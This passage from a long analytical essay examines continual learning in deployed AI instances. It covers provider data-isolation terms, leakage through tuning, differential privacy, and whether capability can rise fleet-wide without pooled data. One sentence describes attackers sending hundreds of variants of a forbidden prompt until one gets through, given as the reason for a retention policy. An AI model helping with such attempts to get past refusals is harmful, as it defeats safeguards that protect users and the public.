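The 2026 studies involved between four and a few dozen users at a time, while a large provider has millions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected each added instance to bring less benefit as the number of instances grew. In his example of a provider deploying AI consultants, each of the first thousand would learn a great deal and each of the next thousand would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

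Whether he is right depends on how often rare situations come up and how much they matter. Suppose each instance does 100 jobs a month, and a certain problem arises once in 10,000 jobs. One instance has about a 1% chance of meeting it each month. A thousand instances do 100,000 jobs, so they will almost certainly meet it, and another thousand would add almost nothing for this problem. If the problem arises once in 100 million jobs, a thousand instances have only a 0.1% chance of meeting it, while a million have about a 63% chance. The millionth consultant is worth having only if many such problems exist and some of them are expensive.

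Many lessons are also too local to help anyone else. Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner thought it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that the right training depends on how the lab prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need its own training. Pooling a thousand labs' experience might teach a model a lot about macrophages in general, but an instance would still have to learn its own lab's slides.

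Patel also suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of instances, so that each tenfold increase would bring the same proportional improvement. For example, if going from 1,000 instances to 10,000 cut errors by 20%, going from 100,000 to a million would also cut them by 20%, but it would take 900,000 extra instances instead of 9,000. Costs in the memory-chip industry followed this kind of curve, falling by a fifth with every doubling of experience. The puzzle results are also consistent with a power law, since each doubling of users added a similar amount, but three points are far too few to establish the shape of a curve.

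This affects whether the provider with the most users will pull away from the rest. In December 2025 Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market, partly because of these shrinking returns and partly because he thought rivals would soon work out how to copy its system. By August 2026, however, he was predicting that more use would keep widening the leader's advantage. If ten times the experience cuts errors by 20%, customers would notice the difference between a provider and a rival with a tenth of its use. But the rival could make up that difference with a somewhat better learning algorithm, without gaining any customers.

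## What data isolation stops and what it lets through

A provider can pool only what its customers let it use, and business customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let them use very little by default. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may not train models on customers' inputs to Claude or its outputs. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use such content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees, which covers more than training models. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google promises not to train or fine-tune any AI model on a customer's data without "prior permission or instruction".

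All three allow some exceptions. Customers can opt in to having their data used for training. Anthropic and OpenAI may use any feedback a customer gives about the service. The companies also collect usage statistics and check for misuse. For some of the newest models, checking for misuse means keeping a customer's data for a while.

### Learning for one customer is allowed

A ban on training shared models doesn't stop a copy from learning for its own customer. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, fine-tuning on a customer's data does not break the training ban if it is solely for that customer's use. OpenAI tells businesses that their custom models "are yours alone to use". Google's exception for a customer's "instruction" covers a request for a model trained on that customer's own records.

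According to Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI*, Vertex AI Agent Builder already creates customer-specific models automatically where they apply, uses them only in that customer's project, and keeps the underlying foundation models frozen. In the earlier notation, the contracts block $M$ unless the customer consents, but do not restrict $U$.

Limits on storage restrict $U$ more than the training bans do. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps none of their prompts or answers after processing a request, so an instance can't learn from them. OpenAI's *Your data* lists the features that don't qualify for zero retention, including fine-tuning jobs, agents and the searchable stores where an agent might keep its notes. OpenAI keeps these until the customer deletes them.

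A customer with zero data retention can still use notes if it stores them itself. Its software sends the relevant notes with each request, and the provider doesn't keep them afterwards. Learning through weights is harder under zero retention, because an adapter for a closed model has to be hosted with the base model, which the provider won't hand over. Strict retention rules therefore push customers towards notes, which work well for facts and local procedures but less well for habits.

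Storing a customer's training data can also help the customer, whose adapter needs retraining whenever the provider replaces the base model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to keep the training examples for retraining and required it to delete them when the customer deleted the tuned model. A hospital that insisted on immediate deletion would have to resupply its examples after every upgrade.

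The terms also limit how a customer can reuse what its AI has learned. With some exceptions, OpenAI's customers may not use its models' output to develop AI that competes with OpenAI's products, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A law firm that trained an open model on three years of its AI's finished work might break such a rule, depending on how it used the trained model. Giving the old notes to a new provider's model to read would probably be much safer.

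### Customers who agree to share

Opting in lets the most data through, because the provider gets whole sessions. For example, a customer that joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train models on everything it submits.

The provider may not need many customers to opt in. Suppose it has 100,000 customers who each give their instances 100 jobs a month, and 5% of them opt in. The provider can then learn from 500,000 jobs a month. A problem that arises once in 10,000 jobs will turn up about 50 times a month, and the provider can train the solution into the next base model. That model goes to all 100,000 customers, so the 95,000 who refused still receive what the provider learned from the others, even though isolation keeps their own lessons from being shared.

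How much the customers who refuse gain depends on who volunteers. If every bank refuses and the volunteers are mostly software start-ups, the base model will get better at programming but learn little about problems that only banks have. Start-ups' sessions won't fill many of a bank's gaps, and Hu and colleagues found that other users' experience helped only where it filled a gap.

Some of a model provider's customers are software companies whose products are used by thousands of firms. The provider has promised such a company not to train on its content, but the company's own contracts determine whether it can pool those firms' sessions, as Cursor does with its users' sessions. A hospital that wants isolation therefore has to check its contract with the company that sells it the finished product, as well as the terms of the company that trained the model.

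### Whether providers can buy or force consent

More customers could permit training on their data if real use becomes the main way that models improve. Patel predicts that providers would then subsidize customers who agree and withhold their best models from those who refuse. He expects the subsidies to go especially to difficult and economically important work, and compares them to Google offering search for free.

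The subsidy is plausible because a version of it already exists. Under its 2024 terms, Google used prompts from the free version of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not prompts from the paid version. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid version's protection even when they used the free one. A small developer elsewhere who used the free version was in effect trading data for access. A bank would want far more than free access, but its sessions are also worth more to a provider that has already seen plenty of ordinary programming.

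Events in 2026 partly tested the threat to withhold the best models. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention on its other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company did this because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Businesses that couldn't accept the 30-day retention had to stay on older models.

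Many of them objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention on its frontier models. Less than three months after its retention requirement took effect, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes consultations with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

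The threat did not work well on these customers, even though Anthropic wanted the data only for safety checks and says it will never train on business data without explicit permission. Businesses that refused a 30-day safety copy would presumably refuse training even more firmly. But Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models from November 2026, still gives 30-day retention as the default, with zero retention as a temporary exception for eligible organisations on some of the models. The customers who got an exception mostly had bargaining power, and they had a rival provider to turn to. Patel's prediction is more plausible for small firms, or if one provider's models get so far ahead that customers have no alternative.

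### Statistics, feedback and published skills

A provider can learn from usage statistics that something has gone wrong without learning how to fix it. OpenAI separates "system data", which includes usage statistics and analytics, from customer content. Google's 2024 terms listed token counts, software errors and "quality and performance metrics" among the data it collected from paying customers. Suppose an airline redesigns its booking site and the share of failed bookings rises from 2% to 30% across 400 customers on the same morning. The provider now knows where to look, and can visit the site itself, work out what changed and train the model on the new layout.

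This works only for things the provider can investigate. The provider can open an airline's website, but if instances at one bank start failing because the bank has changed its internal approval process, a rising error count won't reveal the new process. The provider can therefore learn useful things about public tools from statistics, but very little about private work.

Feedback is more detailed but depends on people bothering to write it. If an accountant reports that Claude keeps applying last year's tax threshold, Anthropic may use the report. But when the accountant corrects Claude during a task by typing "use the new threshold", the training ban covers that message because it is part of what the customer submitted. Of the 40 corrections a month in the earlier example, perhaps one would reach the provider as feedback.

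Users can also publish what they have learned. ChatGPT lets people build customised versions called GPTs, with their own instructions and documents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, anyone who shares a GPT with others gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use it, modify it and distribute any part of it. An accountant who has spent a year refining instructions for reconciling invoices can share them with thousands of strangers by publishing a GPT. Published skills are easy to read and work with many models, but people tend to publish what they don't mind competitors having, so publishing spreads common techniques better than the knowledge that gives a firm its advantage.

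### A learning algorithm tuned on customers' results

In the hardest route to classify, the provider collects no lessons and only measures which customers' instances improved. Suppose a provider has two versions of its note-writing routine for accounting agents. Version A saves a note after every correction, while version B saves one only after the same correction has been made twice. The provider gives each version to 1,000 firms. After a month, each firm's software reports only "yes" or "no", depending on whether its instance now needs fewer corrections. Version A gets 620 yeses and version B gets 540, so the provider ships version A to everyone.

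No invoice or note has left any firm's account, and the provider has shipped only an algorithm. But it chose that algorithm with help from 2,000 customers, so by the earlier section's test it has run a small $M$. What it learned is very general, and few firms would mind.

Suppose the two versions of a hospital agent's routine differ in a single line. One contains the instruction "for this insurer, try billing code 4417 first" and the other has 4418. Hospitals again report only whether their instances improved. When the provider ships the better version, it includes a billing code learned from hospitals' rejected claims, although no hospital ever sent the provider a claim. The procedure is the same as before, but the candidates are more specific. An automated search that writes and tests thousands of routines could go from testing general methods to testing particular facts without anyone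 noticing.

The number of candidates limits how much information can get through. Choosing one of $K$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so a choice between two conveys at most one bit. A hundred such choices convey at most 100 bits, which is about Hinton's estimate for one sentence and far less than the billions of tokens Cursor collects. But 20 yes-or-no choices can pick out one item from a list of a million, which can be enough to identify a billing code or a takeover target. Richer reports would carry more. If each hospital sent back a suggested change for every weight in the model, the provider would be doing federated learning.

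The contracts were written with training in mind, and some cover this case better than others. OpenAI's promise not to use content to "develop or improve" its services would seem to cover it, since somebody has to examine the customer's work to decide whether the instance improved. Anthropic's ban on training models might not cover tuning a note-writing routine, though its confidentiality clause limits what else it can do with customer content. Google's bans on training and fine-tuning might not cover it either. A customer that cares about this should ask for a clause about measurements of its results.

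OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across a customer's stored sessions and sends OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI built it for safety, but similar software could report whether an instance had improved.

### How differential privacy limits what tuning can reveal

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a number on how much one participant can affect a published result. Let $T$ be the tuning procedure, $D$ the results from all the customers and $D'$ the same results with one customer removed. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes $S$,

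$$P[T(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[T(D') \in S]$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so one customer's participation can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. An outcome that had a 20% chance without the bank's results has at most about a 22% chance with them. Somebody who studies the finished algorithm can conclude very little about the bank.

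The provider does this by adding random noise to the counts before it compares them. A single firm can change one count by at most 1, and for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the standard method adds or subtracts an average of 10. In the accounting example, version A led by 80. The noise would reverse that result less than once in a thousand tries, so the provider still learns which routine is better.

If code 4418 helps at only one hospital, however, the counts might be 1 and 0. With the same noise, the provider would pick the right code barely more often than by tossing a coin. Differential privacy therefore lets through lessons that many customers support and blocks those that come from one customer. This is roughly what most customers would want, but pooling can't spread a rare and valuable discovery until many others have made it too.

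The protection weakens with each test on the same customers. If the provider runs 100 tests on them, each with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the simplest accounting gives a total of 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. A guarantee that an outcome is at most 22,000 times more likely offers very little protection. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but that total still grows with every test, so the provider has to add more noise, run fewer tests or use new customers each time.

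The protection also depends on whether the provider applies $\varepsilon$ to each firm or to each correction. If it applies to each correction, a firm that supplies 40 corrections would have a total $\varepsilon$ of 4, and its participation could make an outcome up to 55 times more likely. A customer should therefore ask for the value of $\varepsilon$, what it applies to and what period it covers.

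Some companies are trying other methods, such as training on artificial data. In *Continual Learning*, a talk published by Sequoia Capital, Karanam describes Trajectory, a start-up he co-founded that helps companies train models on their own products' use. Asked about differential privacy, he said a company can sample the general distribution of its customers' data, generate artificial examples that resemble it, and train on those. These examples could carry far more information than a series of yes-or-no tests because they can be as long and detailed as real sessions. But artificial data has no built-in limit on what it reveals. If one hospital has an unusual kind of claim and the generator imitates it closely, the training set will contain the hospital's secret. Karanam gave no measurements of how well the method works or how much it leaks.

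### When separate copies learn the same lesson

Two customers' instances can learn the same lesson even if nothing passes between them. If the 300 hospitals in the earlier billing-code example are isolated, their instances still learn from the insurer's rejections of the same kind of claim. The instances also share a base model and a learning algorithm, so many of them will write nearly the same note.

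One way to tell a flow from a coincidence is to ask whether the second hospital's instance would have learned the lesson if the first hospital had never used the product. If so, the lesson didn't have to cross the boundary between them. Differential privacy also compares results with and without one customer, so it limits flows but not coincidences. It isn't meant to prevent coincidences, because a hospital can't claim to have lost a secret that every other hospital would have found out anyway.

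OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude independently developed information from their confidentiality duties, and OpenAI warns customers that other users may receive similar output. So if a company's AI proposes a pricing strategy and a competitor's AI proposes the same one a week later, the match doesn't prove a leak. The company could get better evidence by planting a made-up detail in its records, such as a supplier with an invented name. If that name appears in another customer's session, coincidence is no longer a reasonable explanation.

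There is evidence that even different models tend to reach the same conclusions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

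The study tested frozen models on a set of questions, so it doesn't measure how similar customers' instances would be after months of separate learning. Instances of one base model begin with identical weights, which should make them agree more than models from different companies. Their separate experience then makes them differ, as Patel expects. Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different lessons. For example, instances at two hospitals should come to agree about an insurer that both deal with, while differing more and more about how their own surgeons like reports written.

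The 20 users whose procedures ended up as a single entry in Hu and colleagues' shared store are a possible example. If those users had been isolated from one another, many of their agents might still have arrived at something close to that entry. Isolated agents could also make the same mistake, for example if an ambiguous rejection notice leads 300 instances to the same wrong conclusion about a billing code.

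Isolation therefore does least to stop lessons that every instance can learn from the outside world. It delays them, because each instance has to encounter the situation itself. A small clinic that sends ten claims a month may take much longer to learn than a large hospital. A better learning algorithm would shorten the delay for both, since each instance would need fewer rejected claims to work out what had changed.

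## The argument that capability can jump everywhere at once without shared data

A provider could keep every customer's data apart and still improve its whole fleet at about the same time, if what it ships is a better way of learning. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A provider can build and ship a learning algorithm without using its customers' data.
2. Data isolation restricts learned content, not software.
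3. One customer's experience is enough for a large gain.
4. Many customers start at about the same time.
5. Therefore capability rises across the fleet, even under full isolation.

Under full isolation, neither a customer's data nor anything an instance learns from it reaches the provider or another customer. This is stricter than the contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer, which let customers share data by opting in or giving feedback. An argument that works under full isolation therefore also works under those contracts.

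### Building a learning algorithm without customers

A provider can write a learning algorithm without reading anyone's records, but it may not be able to write a good one. Hanson thought that being much better at learning meant being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, and a provider that never sees a radiologist's work may not know what radiologists' AI instances need.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this worry confuses a trained network with the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but one algorithm, AlphaZero, trained networks for both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it can also control robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026)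 gives the more recent example of reasoning models, which developers debugged on school mathematics and simple coding problems before the models proved useful in many other fields.

A provider can also test for this kind of transfer. Forethought suggests developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then checking whether it also works on *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. The provider would keep the methods that transfer and repeat the process. Human learning transferred to office work without any such test during evolution.

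Reed (2026) doubts this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed asks how human or AI researchers inside a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without varied real problems to test them on. He points to SWE-Bench, a programming test. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so a model can raise its score without doing more useful work.

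This is a strong objection to a provider that never sees real work, but every large provider sees some. Its own staff write code, and Reed accepts that coding, along with some marketing, communications and legal work, is an exception for this reason. A provider could also hire people to do other kinds of work. For example, it could learn nearly as much from a few hundred bookkeepers as from comparing two note-writing routines across 2,000 accounting firms, because choosing between two methods takes far less evidence than learning a whole job.

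Hiring works less well in fields where results take years, or where nobody who is good at the work wants to be recorded doing it. The first premise is therefore true, but an algorithm built this way will probably be best at learning work that resembles the provider's own. Software companies would gain the most, and a shipping insurer might gain little.

### Why isolation leaves software alone

Contracts restrict what a provider may do with customers' content. Full isolation rules out tuning a learning algorithm on customers' results, so a new release of the algorithm contains none of that content. Strict retention rules can still stop an instance from storing what it learns.

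A customer might also refuse to let an AI learn for reasons unrelated to data. For example, a hospital might test every system before using it on patients and forbid any change afterwards. An instance that learns at work changes every day, so the hospital would turn the learning off, even if it were willing to share all its records with the provider. Stopping capability from rising across a fleet would require a rule like this against change, because rules about data don't prevent it.

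### A model of learning alone and learning together

Some arithmetic helps to show how much isolation could cost. Suppose an instance's failure rate after $n$ tasks is

$$f(n) = 0.5 \times \left(1 + \frac{n}{10}\right)^{-0.3}$$

In this example, a new instance fails half of its tasks and then improves along a power law, the kind of curve that fitted the memory-chip makers. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a curve for AI instances across a real fleet.

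Now suppose there are 1,000 customers, each of whom has done 1,000 tasks. If the provider pools their experience, and another customer's task is worth a fraction $w$ of one's own, each customer's effective experience is

$$n_{eff} = 1{,}000 + 999 \times 1{,}000 \times w$$

| Situation | Effective tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | 0 | 50% |
| Alone, after 30 tasks | 30 | 33% |
| Alone, after 1,000 tasks | 1,000 | 12.5% |
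| Pooled, another's task worth a thousandth | 1,999 | 10.2% |
| Pooled, another's task worth a hundredth | 10,990 | 6.1% |
| Pooled, another's task worth a tenth | 100,900 | 3.1% |

A customer whose AI learns alone gets most of the improvement. Even if another customer's task is worth a tenth as much for learning as one's own, learning alone lowers the failure rate by 37.5 percentage points, and pooling lowers it by only about nine more. But the isolated AI still fails four times as often as the pooled one, 125 times in a thousand tasks against 31. A customer who uses the AI to draft routine emails would notice the 37.5-point drop. If each failure sends a payment to the wrong account, the customer will care much more about the fourfold difference.

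Under the formula, pooling multiplies each customer's effective experience by $1 + 999w$, so a provider could get the same result without pooling by shipping an algorithm that learns that many times as much from each task. The algorithm would have to be about twice as efficient if $w$ is a thousandth, and about 100 times as efficient if $w$ is a tenth. An algorithm ten times as efficient as the original would bring an isolated customer to 6.3% after 1,000 tasks, close to what pooling achieves when $w$ is a hundredth.

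In practice, $w$ wouldn't stay constant. Hu and colleagues found that other users' experience stopped helping once an agent had enough of its own, which suggests that $w$ is high for a newcomer and falls towards zero for routine work. In the model, the difference between pooling and isolation is also largest for newcomers. With pooling at only a thousandth, a customer who joins after the others have done their 1,000 tasks each effectively starts with 1,000 tasks of experience and a failure rate of 12.5%. Under isolation, that customer starts at 50% and needs 1,000 tasks of its own to reach 12.5%.

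### Whether one customer can teach an instance enough

People disagree most about the model's assumption that an instance improves along such a curve from one customer's work.

Human employees are the obvious reason to think that deployed AIs could all improve without sharing data. A new bookkeeper learns a firm's business from that firm alone, without needing other firms' records. The bookkeeper starts with years of schooling, but a base model starts with its training, which plays a similar role. Small-scale tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues also support this, as agents improved a great deal by learning only from their own earlier tasks.

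Those agents learned mostly through their context windows. Learning through weights has a worse record, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Every successful commercial system that updates its weights from use has had to learn the same thing from many people. Cursor's Tab feature, for example, learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which edits programmers will accept. A single session may contain plenty for a person to learn from but too little to train a better model.

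The essay illustrates the gap with Llama 3 70B, an open model. The model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token it reads in its context window. During training, it stored an average of about 0.075 bits in its weights per token, roughly 35 million times less. These figures measure only storage, and much of the 320 kilobytes could be irrelevant. Still, they help explain why a model can pick up a colleague's writing style in an afternoon, while training the same style into its weights takes so many examples.

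Dwarkesh Podcast proposes two ways around this. One is to train the base model to make the same predictions as a copy that still has the whole session in its context. The comparison gives a training signal for every token instead of a single one at the end. SDPO, which did best in Fallah and colleagues' tests, works similarly. Its success is some evidence that the problem is easier than Cursor's numbers suggest, at least for a single kind of behaviour.

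A more speculative idea is for the instance to build a simulation of its customer's work and practise in it. The essay also calls this dreaming, although it would change the weights, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic features of that name rewrite notes. EfficientZero already does something similar with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice who had also played for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. An instance could do this inside the customer's account, so isolation would not prevent it. The customer would pay for computing power instead of waiting for the instance to gain experience.

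Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think this is the wrong direction and call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarises it, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world while it works. If they are right, an instance that practised on a simulated insurer would get very good at dealing with the simulation but would still have to learn from the real insurer's letters.

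#### The case for a far more efficient learner

Forethought accepts that today's algorithms need far too much data to learn every job in the economy. It expects this problem to disappear after what it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Forethought argues that these systems, working inside a data centre, would replace today's algorithms with one that learns a job from as little experience as a person needs, or less.

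Forethought describes several ways AI could learn much more from each example. AI researchers could improve training itself, though Forethought is unsure whether training language models has become much more sample-efficient so far. They could extend learning in context, so that an instance carries forward a store of "thoughts" to draw on instead of a list of words. They could generate practice data from a few real examples. They could also search for an entirely different approach, since human brains show that much more efficient learning is possible.

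With such an algorithm, data would be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. This method pools data, but for skills specific to one position, Forethought expects the AI to shadow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would, which requires only one customer.

Forethought also thinks it would be commercially attractive to keep what AI learns from each company separate. Many companies won't share their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer them exclusive deals, under which an AI learns from one company's data and works only for that company. It concedes that learning would be slower than with pooled data, but guesses that AI would still learn to automate most work in competitive industries within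 a year of the intelligence explosion.

This is close to the argument in the five numbered steps, but it makes an unusually strong claim at the third step. It depends on the intelligence explosion happening, and informed people disagree about that. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering that experiments need, but doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature". If Lambert is right, experiments will get much cheaper without necessarily producing a new kind of learner.

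Past progress doesn't settle the matter either. Forethought's argument depends on better algorithms, whereas Reed notes that improvements in what models get out of their computing power seem to come largely from better data. Patel reports that a study he commissioned found the same for pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) between 2019 and 2026. But the better data came mainly from improved methods of filtering text and generating more of it, which AI researchers can work on without customers or expertise in any other field.

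#### The case for long and varied contact with the world

Reed thinks sample efficiency is the wrong thing to focus on, because most jobs have no samples, and even a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. The internet is full of advice about raising money for a company, but it contains hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing it. For most work, training a model on what people have written is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself.

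Reed adds a more speculative reason, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information doesn't exist anywhere until people act. A company finds out whether customers like its product when they buy it or don't, and no simulator, however capable, can produce that answer in advance. Reed has seen something similar when playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks beforehand, but the plan is irrelevant about five minutes into the game.

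Reed offers all this against the idea that AI could become superintelligent in a data centre, and it is a strong objection to that idea. It is weaker against isolated instances, because they aren't in a data centre. An instance that works for a start-up sees whether customers accept or refuse the company's products. Reed concludes that AI has to learn from deployment, and a fleet of separately learning instances is a form of deployment.

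His argument does weaken the third premise where a single customer provides too few examples to learn from. If a start-up raises money every two years, its instance would need ten years to see five rounds, by which time the investors and the fashions would have changed. A provider that pooled 1,000 such companies would see 500 rounds a year. By contrast, a medium-sized firm might generate 1,000 examples of invoices in a month.

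Dwarkesh Podcast argues that progress depends not only on the number of examples but also on whether an AI can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add a feature to identical copies of a program, and comparing the results shows which choices helped. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election, so an instance that wins one trial has no good way to tell which of its hundred decisions won it. Pooling would help, since cases at other firms provide rough comparisons, but those cases would differ in so many ways that learning might still be slow.

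So one customer's experience is enough for an AI to improve greatly at work that is frequent, gives quick feedback and varies within limits. Much office work is like this, but most of the decisions a chief executive is paid to make are not. For those, an isolated instance would have to rely on what its base model had already learned.

### Shallow adaptation and deep new skill

A large gain could also mean two different things. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines, drew this distinction when Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only vaguely announced continual learning for 2026. In his view, pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative ability only in narrow skills that developers have chosen and set up by hand before release.

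Nesov argued that continual learning could be worth a lot of money and replace many workers even if it only adapted an instance to its current job at a shallow level. This shallow adaptation would not by itself give the instance any deep new skill. That would require something like an AI that ran reinforcement learning on itself whenever it needed a skill it lacked. He therefore didn't expect continual learning alone to bring forward human-level general AI between 2026 and 2028.

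The unevenness he described has become more extreme since then. Patel observed in November 2026 that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Labs had spent years deliberately applying reinforcement learning to mathematics, but not to editing videos for one particular podcast. Much of what GPT-6 lacks there may be shallow in Nesov's sense, such as knowing what this audience likes, which clips worked last month, and how long an introduction should be.

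An accounting agent that remembers which suppliers send invoices late has made a shallow adaptation, while one that taught itself to spot kinds of fraud no auditor had described would have gained a deep skill. The experiments so far offer better evidence for shallow adaptation than for deep skill. Notes mostly helped agents with situations they had met before, and the adapter that made Qwen better at unfamiliar puzzles was trained to imitate a stronger model.

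*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, suggests that learning in context mostly recombines ideas a model already has, while learning in weights could let it form new ones. This remains a hope, because the designs it discusses, Google's Titans and HOPE, have only been trained from scratch in small versions. If it worked, a provider could ship it like any other algorithm. An instance could then run its own reinforcement learning inside one customer's account, as long as that customer's work offered something to practise on and a reward that was hard to game. A software company could supply both. Keeping customers' data separate would prevent neither kind of learning, but there is already good evidence that one ordinary customer can provide enough experience only for the shallow kind, which recombines existing ideas.

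### Who starts when

AI companies have strong reasons to release any advance quickly, so Patel thought the public would first see a broken early version of continual learning and have plenty of warning before a good one. He did not expect a company to announce at a launch event that it had solved the problem. In December 2025, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which companies have kept improving since GPT-3. He predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that matching human learning would take another five to ten years.

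Patel has since shortened his forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that the speed of progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects one year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Companies are still in a hurry, so his reason for expecting imperfect early releases still applies, but the time between a poor version and a good one could be much shorter than he used to think.

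Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. Patel argues that once models learn mainly from use, a company that waits four months to release one gives up four months of learning. This reason to release early depends on pooling. Under full isolation, the company would lose no learning by waiting, because it would never receive customers' lessons. It would still lose sales, and customers who started using rivals' models would then find it hard to switch. But with one less reason to release early, a provider might hold an algorithm back until it worked well. Improvements would then arrive less often and in larger steps.

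Each release reaches the whole fleet. If the early versions are poor, capability rises everywhere in small steps, and would jump only if the provider skipped those versions.

#### A common start is not a common level

When a release arrives, it changes how fast instances improve, which makes no visible difference at first. The formula above shows what happens next for three isolated customers that turn on the same algorithm on the same day.

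| Customer | Release day | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 10 tasks a month | 50% fail | 41% | 23% |
| Mid-sized firm, 1,000 tasks a month | 50% fail | 12.5% | 6% |
| Bank, 100,000 tasks a month | 50% fail | 3.2% | 1.5% |

All three start at the same level, but within a month they differ widely. An instance needs about 91 tasks to halve its failure rate. The clinic takes nine months to complete that many, the mid-sized firm about three days, and the bank less than an hour. The release has made the customers less equal than when they all had the same frozen model.

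A better algorithm would speed up all of them in proportion. If it learned ten times as much from each task, the clinic would halve its failure rate after nine tasks, in less than a month. But it couldn't make feedback arrive sooner. If an insurer takes three weeks to reject a claim, no instance can learn from the rejection before then, and the bank's figure of less than an hour can't hold for any work whose results take longer than that to appear.

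Customers also won't all turn the feature on at the same time. Forethought lists several causes of delay: employees may resist their own replacement, some companies won't trust an AI company to keep its agreement, and companies run by people tend to be slow to adopt new technology. It thinks such delays won't last in competitive industries, because a firm can't wait long once a competitor has adopted AI.

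A firm that adopts late can soon close most of the gap, because an instance improves fastest at the beginning. Suppose two firms each do 1,000 tasks a month, and one starts in January and the other in July. When the second firm starts, its instance fails 50% of its tasks, while the first firm's fails about 7%. One month later the figures are 12.5% and 7%, so the gap has shrunk from 43 percentage points to under six. Even if adoption is spread over half a year, then, most of the fleet could be much better by the end of it. This assumes that the late starter gets the same algorithm and does as much work. A firm that delays because it has little for an AI to do would catch up more slowly.

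The kind of learning also affects who can start. A provider can offer note-taking to everyone on the same day, but private weights are expensive to serve, so large customers are likely to get them first. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a scenario in which companies pay for a private version of a model that keeps training on their code, internal documents and public Slack messages. Some companies could easily justify the expense, since a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. But the essay predicts that in the earliest uses of weight-based learning, a provider will compute an update once and share it with many users.

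Under full isolation, such a shared update could draw only on material from outside the customers' accounts. The essay's example is recent news. A provider could, for instance, train every customer's model on tax changes as soon as a government published them. All the models would then gain the same knowledge at once, without the provider breaking a promise to any customer.

The rise might spread beyond one provider's fleet, because rivals would probably copy the algorithm. Patel suspected that staff changing employers, rumours and reverse engineering had already kept any company from staying far ahead. The copied algorithm would not include anything the first provider's AIs had learned, so each rival's customers would also begin at the start of the curve, perhaps some months later.

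### When one customer is as large as a pool

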